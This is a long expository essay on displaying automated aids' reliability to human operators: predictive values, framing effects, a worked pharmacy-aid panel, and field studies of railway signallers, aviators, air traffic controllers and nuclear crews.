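A pharmacist who hears that the aid "catches 90% of wrong bottles" may easily think that a flagged bottle is 90% likely to be wrong. The mistake is to confuse a share of the wrong bottles with a share of the alarms. Converting one into the other requires the base rate, which is the share of all cases that contain a signal:

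PPV = hb / (hb + (1 − c)(1 − b))

NPV = c(1 − b) / (c(1 − b) + (1 − h)b)

PPV and NPV are the positive and negative predictive values, h is the hit rate, c is the correct-rejection rate and b is the base rate. If half the bottles were wrong, both predictive values would be 90%. If only 1% were wrong, 8% of alarms and 99.9% of all-clears would be correct. The aid would be equally good in all these pharmacies, so a supplier can't give one pair of predictive values that holds for every customer.

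The negative predictive value can also make a poor aid look good. A box that never flagged anything would be correct for 90% of the bottles in the example, and for 99% if only 1% were wrong. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports a comparison on mammograms that has this problem. Radiologists detected 88.6% of cancers, and an AI working alone detected 74.4% when only its "elevated risk" results counted as alarms. The AI missed more than twice as large a share of the cancers, but its negative predictive value was 99.8%, compared with 99.9% for the radiologists. The published rates imply that only about five or six women in 1,000 had cancer, so a program that cleared everyone would have scored about 99.5%.

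*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* tracks the share of all-clears that are wrong and the share of alarms that are false in breast screening. For invasive cancers, its charts run from 0 to 0.70% for wrong all-clears and from 60% to 100% for false alarms. A radiologist who saw only the first figure might think the AI nearly perfect, while one who saw only the second might think it nearly useless.

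### Three kinds of figure in one experiment

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, directly compared overall accuracy, predictive values, and hit and correct-rejection rates. Sixty university students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair while also looking for a person in drone photographs. They could see only one task at a time, and each switch took half a second. An automated detector called out "Danger" when it found someone and otherwise stayed silent.

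Each participant saw one kind of figure throughout, and first had to calculate it correctly from an example. They did 50 ten-second trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one, in varying order. A person appeared in 30% of the trials. The researchers counted reliance, in the narrow sense used in alarm research, as neither reporting a threat nor checking the photographs when the detector was silent:

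| Detector | Figures on display | Reliance | Score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliable | Overall accuracy: 74% | 47% | 10.6 |
| Less reliable | Predictive values: 54% and 92% | 84% | 11.0 |
| Less reliable | Hit and correct-rejection rates: 87% and 69% | 38% | 9.9 |
| More reliable | Overall accuracy: 90% | 80% | 12.2 |
| More reliable | Predictive values: 78% and 97% | 91% | 12.2 |
| More reliable | Hit and correct-rejection rates: 93% and 89% | 60% | 11.4 |

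Participants shown hit and correct-rejection rates scored significantly lower than those shown predictive values or overall accuracy. They switched away from the joystick task more often and did worse at it, without detecting threats more accurately. Du and colleagues therefore advise designers not to show these rates directly. Participants shown predictive values relied on the automation most, but they did not score significantly higher than those shown overall accuracy.

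The kind of accuracy figure did not significantly affect trust or how often people reported a threat based only on the detector's alarm. Everyone checked many of the alarms, and some said they preferred looking at the photographs to doing the dull joystick task.

The researchers' argument for predictive values contains a mistake, though it does not undo their result. They reason that if the detector is right in 92% of the cases where it stays silent, the operator should check the other 8%, but the operator can't know which ones those are. So if leaving one silent case alone is the better bet, leaving them all alone is too. With the less reliable detector, checking a silent case could gain at most about 0.4 points on average, and it took time from a joystick task worth up to 10 points. Participants probably should have left almost all silent cases alone, and those given predictive values came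 closest to doing so.

The comparison also put the hit and correct-rejection rates at a disadvantage, because participants weren't told the base rate and had to estimate it before they could work out how much to trust an alarm. Few people do that calculation well even when they have all the numbers. In Du and colleagues' example, an airport scanner detects 95% of threats and correctly clears 95% of harmless bags, but only 16% of its alarms are true because just one bag in 100 contains a threat.

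All the groups saw percentages, but the researchers cite earlier work in which people reasoned more accurately from counts. The less reliable detector's positive predictive value can be written as a count, "Of 24 alarms, 13 were real," which also shows how many cases the figure is based on.

### Telling operators about false alarms

In Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, the researchers asked 70 people to find mines in sonar images of the seabed, half of which contained one. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it took for a mine. It was right on 83 of every 100 images at both of its settings, but made different errors:

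| Setting | False alarms | Misses | Alarms that were true | Silences that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 6 | 11 | 87% | 80% |
| High false-alarm rate | 12 | 5 | 79% | 88% |

Before each block of images, the researchers told one group which setting the aid was using and how many false alarms to expect. They warned the other group only that the aid was imperfect and its settings could change. During the main task, neither group learned whether its answers were right.

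The informed group trusted the aid more at both settings. When the aid raised more false alarms, the uninformed group became more willing to report a mine, even though mines were no more common, while the informed group hardly changed. But the information did not make people significantly better at telling mines from other objects. Averaged over both groups, participants were right on 81% or 82% of images with the aid, and on 84% in their second block without it.

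The script's wording was misleading. It led the informed group to expect false alarms on 12% or 24% of all trials, but these were shares of the images without mines. The shares of all trials were 6% and 12%. At the high setting, the aid raised 57 alarms in 100 images. Someone who expected 24 of them to be false would have doubted 42% of the alarms, when only 21% were false.

People trusted the aid more after hearing an exaggerated error rate, but the script also explained that their commander had chosen the setting, which made false alarms sound like part of a plan. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the explanation. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies present the positive predictive value instead. Presenting both the positive and negative predictive values would have been even more useful, because they show that alarms were more likely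 to be correct at the low setting and silences at the high one.

Recent clinical evidence on warning people about errors is indirect. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, a review of AI in lung cancer detection, cites research suggesting that training radiologists to expect both false positives and false negatives would reduce the influence of wrong results.

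A study described in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) shows why some protection is needed. Its 60 mammograms included 14 AI false negatives and 14 false positives. Where the AI gave a false negative, radiologists working without it had a 32% higher sensitivity than those using it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the ten readers saw suspicion scores on the regions that the AI marked. These scores applied to single outputs, so readers could not learn from them how often the AI missed a cancer without marking anything. An error rate from ordinary screening would not have helped much either, because the researchers had chosen a test set with unusually many AI errors.

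### "80% correct" or "20% wrong"

"The aid is right 80% of the time" and "the aid is wrong 20% of the time" describe the same record. If operators rely on the aid more after reading the first sentence than after reading the second, at least one sentence has misled them. Psychologists call this attribute framing, describing one feature in positive or negative terms. Goal framing stresses either what people gain by acting or what they lose by not acting. In 2005, Lacson, Wiegmann and Madhavan applied both ideas to research on compliance with automation and reliance on it.

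A later test found no significant effect of positive or negative wording. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 30 people in a driving simulator with an automated car that gave correct advice at a junction 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. Before each drive, the screen described either the car's chance of success or its chance of failure. The 75% car was said to have either "a relatively high chance" of success or "a relatively low chance" of failure. Trust averaged 3.47 out of 5 with the positive wording and 3.56 with the negative, and people followed the advice about equally often.

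This is weak evidence that framing is harmless. Only ten people drove each car, and each saw both wordings several times, so they could notice that the two meant the same. "A relatively low chance of failure" is also reassuring, and a bare "25% wrong" might have worried people more.

Framing can affect how people search even without an aid. In *Framing and Context Effects in Visual Search Training*, Lacson, Gonzalez and Madhavan (2008) had 90 people look for weapons in X-rays of luggage or for fruit among vegetables. One group gained 50 points for finding a target and lost 350 for missing one, while another gained 350 and lost 50. Finding a target was worth 400 points more than missing it in both groups, so the best strategy was the same. The group with the larger penalty reported targets more readily, which was closer to the best strategy, but was worse at telling targets from other objects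 (a d' of 1.94, against 2.31). A display that emphasizes misses might likewise make operators raise more alarms without making them look more carefully.

General descriptions of automation can matter too, at least at first. In experiments reported in *Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009), subtle differences in the description of an automated system changed what people expected of it and how much they depended on it. The effect persisted through some successes and failures but disappeared as people gained experience and judged the system by the errors they had seen when the alarm sounded. Wording therefore probably matters most for new operators and for those who seldom find out whether the system was right.

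In research described in the University at Buffalo's *Building trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), people forgave an AI's small mistakes more readily if they had heard that it was competent, but lost trust after a major mistake whatever they had heard. Trust ratings are not a safe way to choose between wordings. In *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance*, Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik (2025) gave 592 people different descriptions of an AI's autonomy and ability to learn, and found that framing affected trust and reliance independently.

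A designer can avoid choosing between reporting successes and reporting errors by stating both, as in "Of 100 answers, 80 were right and 20 were wrong." This is slightly longer, but operators see both figures together.

### The aid's record beside the operator's own

People can interpret a count of the aid's errors better when they have something to compare it with. Du and colleagues report that in one of the soldier-detection experiments, students rated their aid more favourably after hearing how many errors it had made. Someone who has just struggled with the same 200 slides knows how hard they were, and so may be less likely to think 20 errors is a lot.

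Showing operators their own record beside the aid's lets them compare the two directly, though most students in those experiments still chose their own answers after seeing such a comparison. The comparison is fair only if both records cover the same cases. A pharmacist who takes over only the difficult bottles will make more errors on them, and might look worse than an aid that could not have handled them at all. Operators must also answer before seeing the aid's answer, because otherwise their record partly measures the aid's performance.

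Even a fair comparison of totals can hide what the operator needs to know. Suppose the pharmacist detects 80% of wrong bottles by eye, passes 80% of right ones, and errs independently of the aid. They will disagree on 260 of the 1,000 bottles, and the aid will be right on 180 of those, or 69%. That seems a good reason to side with the aid, but the figure combines two very different situations:

| Disagreement | Bottles | Aid is right |
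|---|---|---|
| The aid flags a bottle that looks right to the pharmacist | 90 | 18 (20%) |
| The aid clears a bottle that looks wrong to the pharmacist | 170 | 162 (95%) |

When the aid and the pharmacist disagree about whether there is an error, there usually isn't one. The pharmacist should expect to find an error in about one in five cases where only the aid raises an alarm, and in about one in 20 where only the pharmacist is suspicious. Since misses are more harmful than false alarms, a second look may still be worthwhile in both situations.

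### A panel for the pharmacy aid

Suppose a second pharmacist later checks every bottle, so the pharmacy knows all the outcomes. It has also slipped in 200 test bottles, 20 of them wrong, which the pharmacist judged by eye without seeing the aid's answers. The panel could then read as follows:

| Text on the panel | Period covered | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged bottles: 90 were wrong and 90 were right. | Last 1,000 bottles | 43% to 57% wrong |
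| Cleared bottles: 10 were wrong and 810 were right. | Last 1,000 bottles | 0.7% to 2.2% wrong |
| Alarms: 18. The usual number is 11 to 25. | Last 100 bottles | Outside this range about one time in 20 |
| By eye, you found 16 of 20 wrong bottles and rejected 36 of 180 right ones. The aid found 18 and rejected 18. | Test bottles, last three months | Too few wrong bottles to tell who finds more of them |

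The first two lines give the predictive values as counts of both right and wrong results. They come first because the pharmacist at the counter needs to know how far to believe a particular alarm or all-clear. The ranges are 95% intervals, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate about 95% of the time. A window of 1,000 bottles keeps them fairly narrow, whereas a one-month window would widen them in quiet months.

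The third line gives an early warning because it doesn't depend on outcomes. It can update at once, while the other lines have to wait for the second check. If a dirty lens stops the camera from recognizing wrong tablets, alarms may drop from 18 to 5 long before anyone confirms a miss. An unusual count is a reason to run a few test bottles, though it doesn't prove a fault, since a bad batch of prescriptions could also cause it.

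The last line compares the pharmacist's record with the aid's on the same bottles. It uses hit rates, but not to help the pharmacist interpret an alarm, which is the use Du and colleagues tested. The pharmacist makes 40 errors in total and the aid makes 20. Most of that gap is false alarms, and a difference of 18 to 16 in wrong bottles found could easily be chance. Saying only that "the aid makes half as many errors" would hide this.

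The panel leaves out the aid's overall accuracy of 90% because that figure doesn't show how often an alarm or an all-clear is correct. Whoever maintains the aid still needs its hit and correct-rejection rates. If the pharmacy's staff became more careful and only 5% of bottles were wrong, the share of alarms that are true would fall from 50% to 32% even though the aid had not changed. The panel should then show that wrong bottles have become rarer, or pharmacists may think the aid is performing worse.

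Many pharmacies would not check every bottle twice. A pharmacy that opened only the flagged bottles would never count the misses, so it would have to estimate the second line from a random sample of cleared bottles. A sample of 100 would contain about one wrong bottle on average, and the pharmacy would need to sample for a long time to get a range as narrow as the one above.

Pharmacists can't make up for this from their own experience. Even if they learned every outcome, more than half of them would see no miss in their first 50 all-clears. *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) examines the difference between described and experienced reliability with phishing warnings. A shared record helps with rare misses because it pools more cases than one person will see.

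The panel's figures and wording need the most care when the aid is new. After 50 bottles, it might show that 4 of 9 flagged bottles and none of 41 cleared ones were wrong. The 95% ranges would be 19% to 73% for flagged bottles and 0 to 9% for cleared ones. The top of the second range is barely below the 10% of all bottles that are wrong, so "no misses so far" would be true but too reassuring.

Printing the count beside the percentage helps people notice such small numbers. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection, the researchers told some participants that an AI had picked the truthful person in one of five sets, "equal to a 20% accuracy rate". Someone guessing among three candidates would get one or none right 46% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of how the AI would do on a sixth set. For the first few hundred bottles, the pharmacy's panel could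 show counts and ranges without percentages, beside the supplier's test results and the base rate in those tests.

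## Whether laboratory findings hold for trained operators and working systems

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online workers. They spent one short session with an aid that erred often, and they lost a few points or coupons for a mistake. A railway signaller may work with the same system for years, seldom see it break down, and be held responsible for the delays it causes. Some experiments did use trained people, such as the instructor pilots in the icing study, but most of the transparency experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed did not.

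Short sessions should exaggerate distrust. Under the formula for revising estimates, one failure can reasonably lower a student's estimate of an aid's accuracy from 93% to 85%. A signaller who has seen a system make 9,990 correct decisions out of 10,000 should lower the estimate only from 99.90% to 99.89% after one more failure. The student also has little time to regain trust. In the life-support experiment, it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure, and a busy working system might make that many correct decisions in an hour. Some experiments also force people to choose between the aid and working by hand, whereas real operators can often take over briefly and then return control to the automation.

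Other features of laboratory experiments should make them underestimate distrust. Participants usually see the aid's answer on every trial, whereas a worker who dislikes a system may be able to switch it off for years and never see it improve. Students also have little skill to rely on instead of the aid, while experts have good reason to be confident in their own. Because frequent failures keep participants alert, experiments may also miss the overtrust that develops after a long run without trouble.

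Low stakes in the laboratory could make disuse more or less common than it is among real operators. A student who chooses their own answers out of pride loses about 50 cents, which probably makes disuse more common. But no student risks blame for an accident, and fear of blame might make a real operator reluctant to leave a decision to a machine.

### What experienced signallers made of their automation

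*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) studied 21 signallers in four UK signalling centres. They supervised Automated Route Setting (ARS), which sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late train should go first. All had used it for at least five years. ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to anticipate its decisions from experience. If they expect a bad decision, they can set the route themselves first or disable ARS on one section of track.

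A researcher sat with each signaller from 4:30 to 6:00 p.m. and noted every five seconds what the signaller was doing. Afterwards, the signallers rated their agreement with 19 statements about ARS. Three signallers happened to be on duty twice, so there were 24 observations at eight workstations.

All but one of the signallers chose to use ARS, and those who did still monitored it and intervened. On average, signallers spent 48% of their time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling. Time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19% and varied a good deal even between signallers with the same workstation and nearly identical traffic.

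The signallers all agreed that ARS performed well in normal running, but strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. Most thought it less competent than themselves, and their overall trust was neutral. From experience, they had formed much the same picture that separate totals for normal and disrupted running would have given them, so a single accuracy figure would probably have added little. People in simulated plants also trusted some parts of a system and not others.

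Balfe and colleagues then compared the signallers who intervened most and least at each workstation. Those who intervened least were more likely to say that they trusted ARS, could rely on it, and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought it was. The researchers concluded that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems, although laboratory studies have found the reverse.

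That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Every signaller agreed that ARS performed well in normal running, so that opinion could not explain why some intervened more than others. If ARS had often failed, its reliability might have mattered more to them than anything else. The comparison also involved only 13 people. The differences are probably not all due to chance, because about three of the 57 tests (19 statements for each of three activities) would be significant by chance, and nine were.

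One of those nine is odd because signallers who intervened less were more likely to agree that ARS "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although it does not. They may have known the system so well that they felt informed, or they may have liked it and so rated everything about it more highly. If liking it raised their ratings, their answers about understanding are doubtful too.

It is also unclear which came first. Signallers who let ARS run come to understand it by seeing what it does, but those who set the route first never learn what it would have done. Lee and See described the same self-sustaining distrust. Showing the planned route a minute ahead would let signallers compare it with their own choice before stepping in, and a log of those comparisons would show whether ARS or the signaller was right more often.

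Balfe and colleagues counted interventions as disuse but did not measure whether they caused or prevented delays, so a signaller who overrides ARS 19% of the time may be preventing delays.

### Aviators whose trust ratings did not predict what they did

The signallers' trust was related to their behaviour, but a US Army study of trained aviators found no such link. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators simultaneously tracked a target, managed resources, handled communications and monitored systems. A panel on the screen let them hand any of these tasks to automation and prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable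 in the other two.

Aviators scored about one point higher on the task for each additional 10% of task time they spent using the automation. But using it did not make the work feel easier, perhaps because they kept checking it.

Aviators who were generally inclined to trust automation gave this system higher trust ratings, but neither that inclination nor the ratings predicted how much they used it. Use depended more on the type of task. Each task came up 68 times, once per aviator per trial. The aviators handed over resource management without a prompt 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. They tended to leave the automation on longer when they switched it on by their own choice than when they switched it on after a prompt.

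Laboratory studies such as Wiczorek and Meyer's had already found that trust ratings can be a poor guide to reliance. The aviator study adds only a little to that evidence, because a sample of 17 people is usually too small to detect a correlation weaker than about 0.5. The signallers' ratings may have matched their behaviour better because they had worked with ARS for years, while the aviators rated a system that was new to them.

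The aviators used the automation about equally often at both levels of reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both good enough. That may have been correct, since 70% reliable automation can still do better than a person busy with three other tasks. The difference was probably also hard to notice within five minutes, because the two levels differed in how quickly and precisely the automation worked. A display of the automation's results might have made the difference clear, but the study did not test one.

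The participants were trained aviators, but the sessions were short, the stakes were low and the automation was new to them. They may therefore behave differently in an aircraft they know than they did in the laboratory.

### False alarms at working radar screens

Laboratory research predicts that people who hear many false alarms will start to ignore alarms or respond slowly, called the "cry wolf" effect. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, a laboratory study of alerts about nearby air traffic, student pilots complied with the alerts less as false ones became more common.

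*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for the same effect in real air traffic control. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may come too close. The researchers examined recorded flight tracks around 495 alerts to see which were false and what the controllers did. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% at one centre to 58% at another.

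The researchers found no cry-wolf effect. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that those controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often told an aircraft to change course before the alert sounded. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper on almost the same data from five facilities, also reports that centres with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close together.

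The study could have missed a small effect. About 270 of the alerts were true. If controllers had ignored one in 50 of them, the records would contain only five or six cases, too few to compare the centres. Every centre also had a fair number of false alerts, so the study could not show how controllers would behave with almost none.

The controllers, however, could see the aircraft on radar and judge for themselves whether there was a conflict, which an operator with only an alarm cannot do. Laboratory experiments have also found a weaker cry-wolf effect when people can check an alarm against the raw data.

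One detail in the records supports this explanation. When a conflict was hard to visualize, controllers relied on the system more, in that they were less likely to act while it was silent, but they complied with it less when it sounded. They most needed the system's help in these cases and were least able to check it. The laboratory finding may therefore also hold for experts when they cannot easily tell whether an alarm is true.

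Studies that only count unanswered alerts can make controllers look more careless than they are. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, many of which were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts between airports and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisances. But they based these estimates partly on how often controllers responded. If researchers treat a lack of response as a sign that an alert was unnecessary, they cannot use the same data to find out whether controllers ignore necessary alerts.

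Some systems are so unreliable that ignoring them is understandable. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts that a system in West Africa produced over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, but missing either of the other two could have been disastrous. The researchers warn that controllers may start to ignore other alarms too if they sound the same as the false alerts. Displaying the system's record would only confirm what these controllers already suspect. They need better alerts and, until they get them, a separate sound for the unreliable ones.

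### Crews in simulated nuclear control rooms

Full-scale simulators come closer to working conditions than most laboratories, and they still let researchers choose what the operators see. In Skraaning and Jamieson's transparency experiments, described earlier, licensed nuclear crews benefited from seeing what small automatic devices were doing, as laboratory research would suggest. They did not benefit from separate displays for an automated agent, so *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* advises caution in applying the principle to automated agents.

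Skraaning and Jamieson also questioned another laboratory finding, the lumberjack effect. According to this finding, the more automation does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails, because they have lost track of what is happening. A meta-analysis of 18 studies supported this, but few of those studies used professional operators in realistic settings.

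Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for this trade-off with licensed crews who carried out procedures in a full-scale simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. As the automation did more, the crews' awareness of the situation improved, and they handled failures no worse.

Christopher Wickens, who led the study of air traffic alerts, had helped to develop the lumberjack model. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the simulator study had not properly tested the effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself is at fault. In the simulator, a valve in the plant would fail to close while the computer support kept working, so the study tested whether automation helps crews to deal with a faulty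 plant.

They also pointed out that the measure of awareness asked how important various readings were, which a well-trained operator could answer without knowing the current readings, and that each condition had only eight crews. The crews' own ratings of how far the automation had left them out of the loop, they added, did fit the lumberjack model.

The first objection is the most serious for display designers, because performance feedback matters most when the aid is wrong. A crew that handles a stuck valve well might still follow wrong instructions from a faulty procedure system.

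*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, also describes a 2009 experiment that comes closer to their claim. Automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the results, videos and interviews for signs that crews had lost track of the plant. They identified 17 probable cases but, after experts examined them, concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. Experts may disagree about such judgments. The experiment also had no group that used less automation, so it could not show whether the automation made crews better or worse at coping with failures.

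Students can sometimes stand in for trained crews. *Novices as models of expert operators*, which describes work at a test facility of the US nuclear regulator, found that students can help identify safety problems related to workload. But students finding a display tiring is little evidence of whether trained crews would believe it. Crews know from training and experience which readings ought to agree, so they can spot incorrect readings that students would have to trust.

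### Automation that pilots seldom see at work

Expertise helps operators less when the automation gives them nothing to judge. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) distinguishes two meanings of "transparent". Human factors researchers usually mean that operators can see into the automation to what it is doing. In other fields, the word means that people can see through the automation as if it were not there.

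Their example of the second kind is MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Emails between its developers and the regulator show that the developers intended it to work unnoticed. It activated wrongly in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. These accidents support Norman's warning about silent automation and show that professional training does not make up for missing information. They can't show which display would have prevented the crashes, because there are no matching flights with a better display to compare them with.

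The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on US fighter jets also takes over from the pilot, but only when it calculates that the plane is about to hit the ground. It then pulls the plane up. A 2016 study by Lyons, Ho and others, cited by Balfe and colleagues, examined test pilots' trust in a prototype. The pilots' trust depended on how often the system gave false alarms, how well it performed, how transparent it was and how familiar they were with the manoeuvre it flew. Laboratory studies have found much the same influences. But the 2016 study was qualitative and did not examine whether pilots who trusted the system less used it differently.

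Personal experience could give a pilot a badly distorted view of such a system. Most pilots will never come close enough to the ground for it to save them, but they might feel it take over when there was no danger. Every activation those pilots had experienced would then be an error, even if the system had saved several colleagues.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system had saved 10 planes and activated unnecessarily 40 times in 500,000 flights across an air force. A pilot who had flown 1,000 times would have about a 2% chance of having been saved and an 8% chance of having experienced an unnecessary activation. Only a record shared between pilots, such as a running total, could show the benefit. An account of each unnecessary activation would help pilots see whether it could happen on their own flights.

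### What watching people at work cannot show

None of the field studies assigned operators to different displays at random. The signallers all lacked the same information about the next route, so their study cannot show whether providing it would make them intervene less. The air traffic centres had different rates of false alerts, but they may also have differed in traffic, training and habits. If the centres with the most false alerts had also trained their controllers to watch the radar most carefully, that training could have hidden a cry-wolf effect.

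People who work badly with automation may also leave the job or never qualify for it. Every signaller in the railway study had at least five years' experience with ARS. If those who could not get used to it had moved to other work, the rest would give too favourable an impression of how new recruits would adapt. Selection could also hide overtrust, since employers are likely to remove controllers who miss true alerts.

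Being watched may also change behaviour. A signaller with a researcher beside him might monitor the screen more than usual, or talk to the researcher and monitor it less. The air traffic study avoided this by using recorded data, but recordings cannot show why a controller did not respond to an alert. The controller may have judged the alert false, failed to notice it, or already dealt with the conflict.

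These limits matter most where field and laboratory findings conflict, as they do on false alarms. The controllers may have kept responding because they could check the radar, because they were better trained than student pilots, or because controllers who stopped responding had lost their jobs. Designers need to know which, because showing raw data beside an alarm should help almost anyone if the radar made the difference, but might do little for a newcomer if training or selection did.

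An employer could test whether a laboratory finding holds for its own operators by introducing a new display at some randomly chosen workstations before the others. A railway, for instance, could show the next route that Automatic Route Setting (ARS) will set at half of its workstations for six months, then compare interventions and delays with those at the other half. It would need to measure delays as well as interventions because signallers would also intervene less if the display merely made them trust ARS more.
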